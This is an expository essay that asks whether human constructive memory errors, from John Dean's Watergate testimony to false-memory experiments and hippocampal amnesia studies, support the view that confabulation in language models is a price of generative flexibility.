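# Constructive Memory and Imagination as an Analogy for Confabulation in Language Models

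## The analogy and its premises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. People who write about AI usually call these statements hallucinations, but some researchers prefer confabulation, a psychological term for a false statement that someone offers as true without meaning to deceive. The term is associated with the theory, held by many psychologists, that human memory is constructive. On this view, a person who recalls an event assembles it from stored pieces and general knowledge rather than replaying a recording. This process sometimes produces errors, but it also lets people combine pieces of the past in new ways to imagine a holiday they have not taken or infer something nobody told them. Some writers on AI extend the idea to language models and treat confident falsehoods as an unavoidable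 result of being able to produce anything new.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent advocate of the comparison. In a StarTalk interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (2026), he said that hallucinations in language models "should be called confabulations". He explained that an event changes the strengths of connections between neurons, and that the person later uses those connections to construct something like the event rather than retrieving a stored file. The result is close to what happened if the event was recent. If it was several years ago, the result is plausible but gets some details wrong, and the person may be just as confident of those as of the right ones. In his account, chatbots also construct an answer when asked, rather than retrieving stored strings of words. He concluded that confabulation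 makes them "much more like people, not less like people".

### John Dean's testimony

Hinton supported the human side of the analogy with the case of John Dean, White House counsel under Richard Nixon. In June 1973, Dean told a Senate committee about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices on Nixon's behalf. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". He did not know that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) treated the published transcripts like data from a memory experiment, comparing them with Dean's account of the two meetings whose transcripts appeared to be unedited.

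The first meeting took place on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, said that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, and praised his work. The opening of the transcript contains none of this. Dean also remembered warning that the matter might one day unravel, but later in the meeting he predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". He was wrong about the gist, or general sense, of what people said as well as their exact words. Nixon did compliment Dean that afternoon about putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot it.

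He did much better on March 21, 1973. For about an hour that day he gave Nixon a report he had prepared beforehand, including the line about a cancer close to the presidency, and his testimony kept the gist of it. Then Haldeman came in, the three men talked for another 45 minutes or so, and Dean lost nearly all of that. Nixon had said again and again that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark, down to Nixon rolling his chair back from the desk, but he placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript has nothing of the kind. (Hinton told Tyson that Dean also put people in meetings they had not attended. Neisser reports misattributed and misdated remarks, but no error of that sort.)

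Yet Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew of it, which was what the senators most wanted to know. Neisser had trouble fitting this into the categories of his field. In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving had separated episodic memory, a person's memory for particular events in their own past, from semantic memory, their store of facts, word meanings and general knowledge. Dean seemed to be recalling episodes, and he often got them wrong, but he was right about a theme that ran through many of them. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that feels like one event but represents a series of events.

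The study gives the analogy limited support. It concerns one man and two conversations, and Neisser himself guessed that reconstruction played an exaggerated part in Dean's testimony, because Dean was ambitious and self-centred. He traced most of the September errors to what Dean wished had happened. The analogy can still use the finding that Dean extracted what his many meetings had in common and dramatised it in scenes that never took place. The same reconstruction therefore produced both his accuracy about the White House and his errors about particular conversations. This does not show that the accuracy depended on the errors. Under questioning from Senator Baker, Dean partly distinguished what he remembered from what he had inferred. He admitted that he could not recall Nixon saying that nobody in the White House had been indicted, and that Nixon's pleasure at the outcome was his own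 inference. But when Baker pressed for exact language, Dean supplied some that the transcript does not contain.

### Marcus's reply

Hinton had made the same comparison in an earlier talk in Toronto, where he cited one of his critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, as an example of human confabulation because, in Hinton's view, Marcus was making up how neural networks work. Marcus replied early in 2024 in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. His central point, a familiar one in cognitive psychology, is that the same error can have many different causes. A man who forgets where he left his keys and a chatbot that produces a false fact may both seem to have failed at remembering, but that doesn't mean the same kind of mechanism failed in both.

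Marcus also thinks the errors look different. He argues that healthy people seldom invent things wholesale, whereas ChatGPT once produced the claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspected a mix-up with a book, *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, whose illustrator, Gary Oswalt, shares his first name.

The point about causes is good, and listing similar errors does not answer it. The chicken is weaker evidence. Some neurological patients invent things at least as odd, and Marcus makes an exception for disorders such as schizophrenia, so his contrast covers only healthy people. His guess about Henrietta's origin also partly supports Hinton's side. If the model took a Gary and a Henrietta from one book and attached them to a different Gary, it made the same kind of error that constructive memory makes, a recombination error, which joins elements of different experiences or facts into something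 new.

Marcus has the stronger argument about storage. He agrees that a neural network does not literally keep its training text. But networks can reproduce long passages almost word for word, and he points to a hundred examples in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hinton's view that these systems only reconstruct text therefore needs qualifying, because they sometimes effectively recite it.

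### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. In training, the network processes stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or only part of one. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the network handles language well. As Hinton remarked in a 2018 lecture that Wright (2026) quotes, it has plenty of linguistic knowledge, but people did not put it there. Companies usually train the network further on people's ratings of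 its answers.

To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The information in an answer can therefore come from the model's weights or from its context. The weights hold what the model retained from training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which includes the question, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that the software has added. A model can copy a fact from its context, but it has to reconstruct a fact that exists only in its weights. When training left too little to reconstruct the fact, the model still produces a next word. The resulting words may be an abstention, such as "I don't know", or a specific, well-formed claim that takes the place of the missing information, such as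 Henrietta.

A theory of reconstruction does not apply to a falsehood that a model copied from its context. In the Financial Times column *It's not only AI that hallucinates*, the columnist asked Microsoft's Copilot for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. Copilot named a German record-holder with a time of 14 hours and 51 minutes, and cited an article about ChatGPT's hallucinations as its source. If the record came from that article, the invention was already in Copilot's context, and Copilot's error was to copy it.

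The human and model cases also differ in subject matter. Dean was recalling his own past, as are the people in most studies of constructive memory. A language model's weights hold no past of its own in that sense, and its errors are mostly about general facts, which belong to semantic memory. The Financial Times columnist, who also started from Dean, suggested that language models reverse his pattern and are better on particulars than on what the particulars mean.

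### The argument in four premises

In his remarks, Hinton likens confabulation in language models to human memory, but he does not say that confabulation has any benefit. That conclusion requires further premises. The full argument is as follows.

1. In people, the process that recombines experience for imagination and inference also produces memory errors.
2. Nobody could remove those errors without losing some of the benefit.
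3. In language models, the process that yields useful new output also produces confabulations.
4. People and language models are alike in whatever makes premise 2 true.

Conclusion: in language models, confabulation is a price of generative flexibility.

The first premise comes from psychology. Its best-known version is Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis's constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, according to which people imagine the future by recombining elements of episodic memory, and this recombination also causes memory errors. Although Neisser did not set out to study imagination, he comes close to this idea when he describes Dean's September testimony as a fantasy of the meeting that had become Dean's memory of it.

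An argument for the third premise predates chatbots. Hinton and two collaborators, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, proposed that a mind has no separate store for each concept. As The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) explains the idea, "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are slightly different patterns over the same set of features, such as furriness and being a primate. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will then guess that gorillas like them too. A drawback is that mixing the features wrongly produces a fantasy creature, neither gorilla nor chimp. To extend the example, if gorillas turn out to hate onions, the guess is false, even though the same step would have produced a true guess if they liked them.

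Even writers who reject the comparison with human minds accept something close to this premise. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) argues that ChatGPT was working as designed when it gave Mars a population of 2.5 billion. Quoc Le, who co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper on checking facts, told the Financial Times that hallucination is a feature when users want creativity and a bug when they want facts.

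Premises 2 and 4 have had much less attention in the public argument. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said that the way neural networks work is "very like the way we work", since they extract structure from data and nobody programs it into them. That could be true without supporting premise 4, which requires a similarity in one particular respect. Nobody can identify that respect until they know whether people's memory errors are hard to remove and, if so, why.

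### A weak and a strong reading

"Confabulation is the price of creativity" can mean two things. On the weak reading, a system's useful novelty and its false output come from the same process. On the strong reading, nobody can remove the false output without losing some of the useful novelty. Premises 1 and 3 apply the weak reading to people and language models, respectively. Premise 2 applies the strong reading to people, and the conclusion applies it to language models.

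The strong reading does not follow from the weak one. The New Yorker goes on to say of the gorilla case that the right learning algorithm might adjust the weights to favour sensible combinations over incoherent ones. If it could do that and still support the guess about onions, then training could suppress the false output and keep the useful one, even though both have the same origin.

A system could also keep the useful novelty without the falsehoods if it still produced bad combinations but a separate process stopped them before they were expressed. Psychologists use the word "monitoring" for the processes that judge whether a mental content is a memory, an inference or an invention. A novelist who makes up a scene has not confabulated, and neither has a witness who says "I may be imagining this", because an invention becomes a confabulation only when it is presented as fact. A defender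 of the strong reading must therefore also claim that no check could catch the falsehoods and let all the useful novelty through.

The strong reading also needs a figure for how many good guesses a system must give up to stop confabulating entirely. Without one, the reading would hold even if the loss were one good guess in a million, which hardly anyone would think worth arguing about.

### What the analogy needs in order to succeed

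In an argument from analogy, we infer that two things that share one feature also share another. The inference works only if the first feature brings about the second (a relevant likeness) and nothing in the new case prevents this (no relevant difference). Here the feature to carry over from people to language models is inseparability. People, if they have this feature, cannot get the benefits of recombination without the errors.

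If the reason is that a brain lacks the resources to keep a full record of its past, it does not apply to a language model with a search engine, which has records to consult, so premise 4 fails. If the reason is that any system that goes beyond what it has encountered must sometimes guess wrong, premise 4 is much more plausible, but the argument no longer needs human memory, since one could make the same case about language models directly. The analogy is most useful between these two cases, where people and models share a specific constraint that researchers have established in people but not yet tested in models.

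Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* proposes one relevant difference: nothing in the process that produces a chatbot's text checks whether the text is true. If people have such a check and models do not, then models confabulate partly because they lack one, and adding it might have few drawbacks. The description fits next-word prediction alone, but it fits less well once engineers add other parts, such as the DeepMind method that Le worked on, which splits an answer into sentences and compares each with Google search results.

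Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" are all metaphors from human mental life, and that none of them helps people understand why chatbots get facts wrong. This is an objection to the label, so a defender of the argument could write "false output" instead and keep all four premises. The conclusion could also be true even if the analogy fails, because language models might be unable to stop producing falsehoods for reasons that have no counterpart in a brain.

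## Constructive memory and its characteristic errors

The evidence for the first premise, that recombination in people also produces memory errors, begins with the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. His book *Remembering* (1932) is the classic source of the constructive view. In his best-known experiment, Cambridge students, colleagues and other residents of the town read a Native American folk tale, "War of the Ghosts", twice at normal speed. About 15 minutes later they wrote down what they remembered, and they did so again after longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years.

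In the story, two young men are hunting seals when five men in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One refuses, because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes along. During the fighting, he hears a warrior say that the young man has been hit. He feels nothing, and thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts." He goes home and tells everyone about it. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

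Hardly anyone reproduced this accurately. As Wagoner recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), canoes became boats and hunting seals became fishing. Place names changed and then disappeared. Readers either left out whatever seemed strange or found an explanation for it. One decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and several took the black thing for the dying man's breath. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* includes a retelling from 20 hours after the reading. In it, the first man declines "on the ground of family ties", and the enemy are said to be ghosts. The wounded person is identified only as "some one", so the hero's death at the end is unexplained.

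Bartlett explained these changes with the schema, which he defined as "an active organisation of past reactions, or of past experiences". A schema is what a person already knows about how things of a certain kind usually go. Bartlett's readers began with a general impression of the story, such as "not English", and built a version that fitted it. The schema supplied plausible details where the real ones were missing and replaced some that did not fit. In *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory* (2012), Schacter credits Bartlett with the idea that the same activity helps people respond to new situations.

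Bartlett chose the story because it was foreign to his readers, which probably made the distortions worse. In *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), Ost and Costall argue that textbooks, and Bartlett's own summaries, overstate what he found. Bartlett's book also contains cases of very accurate recall, including a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of past cattle deals and a woman who remembered two of the story's proper names after ten years. Ost and Costall take schema theory to predict distortion mainly when the material does not fit what the person already knows but can be made to fit. Bartlett's original result had little support from later experiments until *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), in which Bergman and Roediger followed his procedure closely and tested recall after 15 minutes, a week and six months. They found that errors increased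 with time.

### Completing a memory from its parts

Bartlett's schema describes what people add to a memory, but not how the brain adds it. Neuroscientists now generally think that different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, process the sights, sounds and feelings of an event. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, binds these features by storing links between them. Later, a cue such as a song reactivates some of the features, and the links reactivate others in a step called pattern completion. General knowledge then fills gaps in the trace (what the brain has kept of the event).

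Suppose someone remembers a birthday dinner at a restaurant they often visit. The candle they remember on the table may come from that dinner, from another dinner there, or from their knowledge of what restaurants are like, and they may be unable to tell which. Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques (2011), in *Memory distortion*, describe an experiment in which people tried to list the objects in an office where they had recently spent time. They often included typical office objects that had not been there.

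Completion can also go wrong without any influence from general knowledge. In 1982, John Hopfield described an artificial network that stores several patterns in one set of connections. When it receives part of a pattern, its units switch each other on and off until they settle, usually into the whole pattern. But if the network has stored too many patterns, or very similar ones, it may settle into a mixture that it never stored. The same rule restores the true patterns and produces the mixtures, which makes this a simple example of the weak reading. However, failures become less common if the network has more units for the same number of patterns, so the error rate here depends partly on capacity.

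### Remembering a word that was never on the list

To measure such errors, psychologists need to know exactly what a person experienced. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, met this need by reviving a neglected experiment that James Deese had published in 1959. In their version, now known as the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, people study a list of words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that are all associated with a word not on the list. Researchers call this missing word, here "sleep", the critical lure. The participants then recall as many of the listed words as they can.

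In the first experiment, with lists of 12 words, participants recalled the lure 40% of the time. In the second, which used more lists, the rate was 55%. On a later recognition test, participants judged the lures to be old rather than new about as often as words they had studied. Schacter and his two co-authors report false recognition rates as high as 80% in these experiments.

The lists vary widely in how often they produce false recall, though. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, 1999) tested 36 of them. At least 60% of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window" after the corresponding lists, but only 10% falsely recalled "king". A single DRM error rate therefore means little, since researchers can raise or lower it by choosing different lists.

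Schacter and colleagues suggest that the useful process behind this error is keeping the gist. Someone who falsely remembers "sleep" has correctly retained what the list was about. Keeping the general meaning helps people apply what they learn to new cases, and may also save storage, since most details never matter again. In support, they point out that patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, make fewer of these errors than healthy people do. A damaged memory is thus less prone to this particular mistake, which is hard to explain if the mistake is simply a sign of bad memory. (There is also some evidence of a link with creative problem-solving.)

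### Gist or association

Whether people could avoid the error while keeping its benefits depends on how it arises. Two theories dominate the discussion.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store two traces of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace holds surface details, such as the exact words, and the gist trace holds the meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, so a person who relies on gist will accept it. A person who can also retrieve the verbatim trace has grounds to reject it. The verbatim trace usually fades sooner, which is why the error can persist while memory for the real words declines. On this theory, storing the gist does not make errors inevitable. A person with both traces could generalise from the gist and use the verbatim trace to answer questions about the list, but storing and consulting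 the extra detail would take more effort.

The spreading-activation account assumes a mental network that connects related words. Hearing "bed", "rest" or "awake" activates that word and passes some activation on to "sleep". By the end of the list, "sleep" may be as active as the words the person actually heard, and the person may even have consciously thought of it. Later, they have to judge whether "sleep" is familiar because they heard it or because they thought of it, and sometimes they judge wrongly. The spread of activation is hard to prevent because it is automatic, and removing the connections would also remove useful associations. If the error can be avoided, it is during the later judgment, when the person could work out where the word came from.

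Each theory explains some evidence better than the other. The list for "king" includes words such as "queen" and "throne", and its theme is about as clear as that of any other list, yet people who study it seldom falsely remember "king". This is easier to explain if the error depends on how strongly the listed words bring "king" to mind. But people also falsely recognise abstract shapes that resemble ones they have studied. Because they had no prior associations between those shapes, similarity or gist explains these errors better. Both processes may well operate, and researchers still dispute whether they are distinct.

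An experiment by Guerin and colleagues, described in Schacter's review, bears more directly on whether the error can be avoided. Participants studied pictures and later saw sets of three, from which they had to pick the one they had studied or reject all three. When a set contained one picture similar to a studied one and two unrelated pictures, they often picked the similar one. When the similar picture appeared alongside the studied one, they overwhelmingly picked the studied one. They must therefore have stored enough detail to tell the two apart but failed to retrieve it in the first case.

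This counts against the idea that gist errors occur because the brain has discarded the details, but it does not show that people could avoid the errors by trying harder. In a third condition, participants saw two similar pictures and an unrelated one. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the details that distinguished the similar pictures, but they still made many false choices. Seeing the original again did help, though a witness in court seldom has that option.

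### Misinformation after the event

A memory can also change because of something the person learns afterwards. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students a series of 30 slides in which a red Datsun turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign (or, in the other version, the yield sign). For 100 of the students, this question named the wrong sign.

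After 20 minutes of unrelated reading and questions, the students looked at pairs of slides and chose the ones they had seen before. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with only 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful replication by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025.

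Deference to the questionnaire by misled students who still remembered the true sign can't explain most of the errors. To check this, Loftus and colleagues ran the experiment with another 90 people, explained its purpose at the end, and asked which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Among the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly, only 12% now answered both questions correctly.

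It is less clear what happened to the original memory. Loftus and Schooler (1985) acknowledged that a misled person might choose the wrong sign either because the suggestion had altered their memory or because they had never taken in the original sign and the suggestion filled the gap. Their critics Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza designed a test that left out the suggested item, so that people chose between the original item and a new one. Misled people did about as well as others, though they should have done worse if misinformation had overwritten the original. Later research with the same kind of test found that misled people took longer to answer, so misinformation does interfere with the original memory but need not erase it.

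In Schacter's account, this error comes from the useful process of updating memories when circumstances change, such as when a friend moves house. In an experiment by Edelson and colleagues, participants watched a film in a group and answered questions about it on their own. Days later, during a brain scan, they saw false answers that they believed came from the other viewers, and many then gave wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. Some kept their wrong answers even after the experimenters told them that the answers they had seen were randomly generated. These lasting errors were associated with more activity in the medial temporal lobes than the temporary ones were, as one would expect if the participants had formed a new memory rather than merely conformed.

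The result supports the weak reading, since the process that stores accurate information apparently stores inaccurate information too. It supports the strong reading less, because a person could in principle update by keeping both versions and a record of where each came from. McCloskey and Zaragoza's test suggests that people often do keep the first version. They then fail to use it when the suggested answer is also an option.

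### Imagining an event into the past

The third error can arise from imagining an event, without false information from anyone else. Garry, Manning and Loftus (1996), in *Imagination inflation*, asked people how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, the participants briefly imagined some of the events, such as breaking a window with their hand, and then rated the whole list again. Of those who had imagined breaking the window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it.

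The 12% means that some ratings would have risen anyway. The study also measured confidence, and a person can become more confident that something happened without seeming to remember it. Mazzoni and Memon later found a stronger effect when British participants imagined a nurse taking a skin sample from their little finger, a medical procedure that nobody performs in Britain. About 30% of them developed a false memory of it, four times the rate among those who only read about it.

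Schacter and his co-authors link this error to simulating events. People who can try out a future conversation in their heads do not have to learn everything by experience. Brain scans show that imagining the future and remembering the past use largely the same network of regions, which may be why people confuse the two. An imagined event becomes a false memory only when the person loses track of having imagined it. *Imagination and Memory*, a review article, finds evidence for this confusion about sources and for a simpler effect in which imagining an event makes it feel familiar. In both cases, the error depends on a later judgement as well as on imagining the event.

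### How accurate ordinary memory is

Researchers designed all these experiments to produce errors, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday memory. The rates also don't measure how much people remember. Koriat and colleagues (2000) contrast older memory research, which asked that question, with newer work on how well people's reports match what happened. For example, a witness who gives only three details, all correct, has remembered little but made no mistakes.

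Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, measured both for real events. One was a respiratory mask fitting that a hospital required of its employees, and the other was an audio-guided art tour that the researchers had set up (TheScienceBreaker, *How accurate is our memory?*). Between two days and two years later, younger and older adults described the event in as much detail as they could. The researchers divided each account into separate details and checked every one they could verify. Between 93% and 95% of these were correct, with little difference by age or delay.

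The participants had forgotten most of what happened, but they had not filled the gaps with inventions. Even the best recall covered only about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Memory specialists had expected more errors. Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* reports that 68 psychologists who specialise in memory read a description of the study and guessed the accuracy rate, and their median guess was 40%.

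The conditions favoured accuracy because nobody asked leading questions or supplied false information, and participants could leave out anything they were unsure of, whereas the students who saw the Datsun had to pick a slide. The people on the art tour presumably had the same sort of constructive memory as the people who "remembered" the word "sleep". If so, constructive memory can have a low error rate when people are free to leave things out, though they may report less.

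People can also remember an event correctly but misdate it. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) tested himself on 2,691 diary notes from the previous 24 years, none of which he had reread. He remembered fewer than two thirds of the events. He dated only 2% of them correctly and was wrong by about a year and a half on average, as often too early as too late.

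## Episodic simulation: imagining with parts of remembered events

Memory errors support the first premise only if they come from the same process that people use to imagine things and draw inferences. Schacter and Addis argued that they do in a 2007 essay in the journal Nature, which *Are memory errors adaptive?* reprints in part. They started from the fact that future events are not exact copies of past ones. Someone who pictures tomorrow's meeting takes elements of earlier meetings and reassembles them into one that never happened in that form. They thought a system that stored rote records would be badly suited to this. A constructive system would do it better, they wrote, but "will occasionally produce memory errors".

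This is the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. Episodic simulation means imagining a specific event that might happen or might have happened, and the hypothesis makes four claims about it:

1. People draw on episodic memory when they imagine such events.
2. They do so by recombining details from different past events.
3. Memory is constructive because it has to serve this purpose.
4. The same recombination sometimes causes memory errors.

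In *Escaping the Past*, Schacter, Addis and Szpunar (2017) argue that episodic memory is prone to error "at least partly" because of its role in simulation. They also accept that semantic memory is critical for imagining the future.

The claim about purpose is the hardest to test, because experiments on living people can show what memory does but not why it evolved that way. The argument for it also has a gap, since a system could keep exact records and still recombine them, as a film editor can cut a new scene from intact reels. *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on time and memory, nevertheless describes a system optimised for flexible recombination as "inherently less suited for rote reproduction". This comes close to the strong reading and needs evidence of a trade-off between flexibility and accuracy.

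### Earlier proposals

Researchers had linked memory to imagining the future before 2007. In 1985 Tulving described the patient KC, who had lost his episodic memory after widespread brain damage. When Tulving asked him what he might do tomorrow, KC could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Tulving concluded that people use one ability, which he called mental time travel, to re-experience the past and "pre-experience" the future. From 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis developed the evolutionary side of this idea. They argued that the advantage of mental time travel was foresight, because remembering last year's drought helps an animal survive only if it affects what the animal does next.

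Other amnesic patients resembled KC. Henry Molaison (HM) lost the ability to form new episodic memories when surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that when asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". The patient DB could not imagine his own future either, but he could discuss problems the world might face, such as global warming, so his loss seemed specific to personal events. These are single cases, though, and KC's and DB's injuries were too extensive to show which part of the brain mattered.

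### Remembering and imagining in the scanner

Addis, Wong and Schacter (2007), in *Remembering the past and imagining the future*, compared remembering and imagining in healthy people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. On each trial, participants saw a noun, such as "dress", for 20 seconds and had to remember a past event or imagine a future one connected with it. The event had to fall within a set period of a week, a year, or 5 to 20 years from the present. Participants pressed a button once they had an event in mind, then spent the remaining time filling in details. The button press let the researchers separate constructing an event from elaborating it. Two control tasks required general knowledge or mental imagery but no personal event.

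Mostly the same brain regions were active when participants remembered past events and imagined future ones, especially during elaboration. Researchers now call these regions the core network, which includes the hippocampus, the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, and the angular gyrus towards the back and side of the brain. The left hippocampus was active in both tasks, which Addis and her colleagues took as a sign that participants were retrieving details of past events. The right hippocampus was active only when participants were constructing a future event, and the researchers suggested that it was recombining those details.

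In a second study from 2007, Szpunar, Watson and McDermott asked people to remember or imagine themselves at events such as a birthday or retirement party, and also to imagine Bill Clinton at one. Many core regions were more active for the participants' own events than for Clinton's, but the hippocampus was not. Schacter, Addis and Szpunar later suggested that imagining Clinton at a party also requires people to combine details, which would hide any difference in hippocampal activity. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

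Some of the activity in the right hippocampus may instead reflect storage, since a person who imagines something new also stores a memory of having imagined it. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) discusses evidence that hippocampal activity during imagining predicts whether people later remember the imagined scene. In *Re-Imagining the Future* (van Mulukom, Schacter and colleagues, 2013), participants imagined 60 future events three times each, and activity in the right hippocampus fell with each repetition. This decline would be expected if the hippocampus had already recombined the parts of each event, but by the third time there was also less new information to store.

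The most thorough recent synthesis supports the overlap but not the special role of the hippocampus in imagining. Teghil, Wiener and Boccia (2025), in *Cortical Gradients Support Mental Time Travel into the Past and Future*, pooled 82 fMRI experiments on remembering one's past and 32 on imagining one's future. Remembering and imagining both activated most of the core network, including parts of the hippocampus and its surroundings. No region was reliably more active for remembering, and only one was more active for imagining, a part of the right temporal lobe that other studies connect with general knowledge. An earlier meta-analysis by Benoit and Schacter had found extra activity in the right hippocampus, and the Open Encyclopedia's entry still says that imagining engages the hippocampus more strongly. However, Benoit and Schacter also included fictitious and counterfactual events, and they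 used only studies that had reported joint activation for memory and simulation.

Teghil and colleagues did not separate construction from elaboration, so they could have missed a brief difference like the one Addis found. Their left hippocampal cluster for imagining was also no longer significant when they added simulated studies with no real effect to allow for unpublished null results. The scans therefore give good evidence that remembering and imagining use much the same network, but rather weak evidence that the hippocampus does extra recombination when people imagine.

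### Amnesic patients and the missing beach

A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. To test whether the hippocampus is necessary for imagining new experiences, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, studied five men with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi. They compared them with ten healthy controls, also men, of similar age, education and IQ. Each participant imagined ten scenes and described them aloud. Seven were everyday settings, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and three were possible events in his own future, such as meeting a friend. The researchers told participants to make up something new rather than describe a memory, and provided a printed card as a reminder of each scene.

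The researchers combined the amount of detail, the participant's own ratings and a scorer's judgement of quality into an index of richness from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects and people, fewer sensory details, and fewer thoughts and actions. They were also more likely to choose descriptions such as "it was a collection of separate images" for what they had imagined. But they reported almost as strong a sense of being there as the controls did, and found the task no harder.

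Hassabis and colleagues tested whether the patients struggled because they could not think of what belongs on a beach. They gave one patient photographs of relevant objects, with matching sounds and smells, and let him keep them throughout, but he did no better.

Elizabeth Race and colleagues later ruled out a general difficulty with storytelling. Their amnesic patients gave poor accounts of both past and future events, but told normally detailed stories about drawings in front of them.

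One of the five men, P01, imagined scenes as well as his matched controls despite severe amnesia. Excluding him did not change the group result. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that his remaining hippocampal tissue was enough for the task, and later scans showed activity there when he imagined scenes. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports a similar case, Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood. P01 and Jon had each lost about half the volume of both hippocampi.

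P01's case is hard to reconcile with Schacter and Addis's account, however it is explained. If a man who cannot retrieve past episodes can still imagine a rich new scene, imagining does not always require episodic retrieval. Hassabis and colleagues drew this conclusion and added that most people can imagine a beach from general knowledge of beaches.

### Scene construction

Hassabis and Maguire (2007) therefore proposed a rival account, in which the hippocampus supports scene construction, the building of a coherent space where the details of an event can be placed. Remembering and imagining both need such a space, so damage to the hippocampus impairs both. The account also explains why these patients get lost, since finding one's way usually involves picturing places. Mullally and Maguire object that the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis does not explain this.

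*How the Hippocampus Influences Future Thinking*, from Neuroscience News, reports a Boston University study that also found that the hippocampus's role lies in constructing the scene. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the hippocampus may retrieve details, join them and arrange them in space. But they make different predictions about errors. If people build new scenes mostly from general knowledge, they have fewer chances to mix up particular past events when they imagine.

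People with hippocampal damage can still recombine some kinds of information. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014), Mullally and Maguire gave patients two tasks about how things might have turned out differently, neither of which concerned their own past. The patients could add and recombine elements about as well as controls. People can therefore produce something new without an intact hippocampus, and this ability may be closer to what a language model does with general facts.

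### Patients who imagined the future normally

Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010) obtained a different result in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*. They tested five patients with damage to both hippocampi and a sixth with large lesions of the medial temporal lobes. The patients could imagine future events normally despite impaired memory for recent events. If this finding is right, imagining the future depends less on the hippocampus than remembering the recent past does.

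Mullally and Maguire reply that the patients were not amnesic. Their memory deficits were mild, and their performance did not differ significantly from the controls'. Patients with that much working tissue might imagine normally for the same reason as P01. This is a fair point about the five with hippocampal damage, but less convincing for the patient with the larger lesions.

Differences in scoring are another possible explanation, because Hassabis and colleagues measured the coherence of a scene, which a simple count of details would miss. But their patients also produced fewer details of every kind, so a count should have revealed a deficit too. A weakness of their scoring is that the main scorer knew who was a patient. A second scorer, who did not know, agreed closely with the first but checked the descriptions of only one patient and one control.

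Even studies of the same patient can reach opposite results. Kwan and colleagues reported in 2010 that HC, a woman with amnesia since childhood, had trouble imagining future events. A year later, another group published *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*. Mullally and Maguire suspect that such patients rely on general knowledge rather than visualising the scene. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon because there are so few patients and their injuries vary so much. The safest conclusion is that severe hippocampal amnesia often, but not always, impairs imagination.

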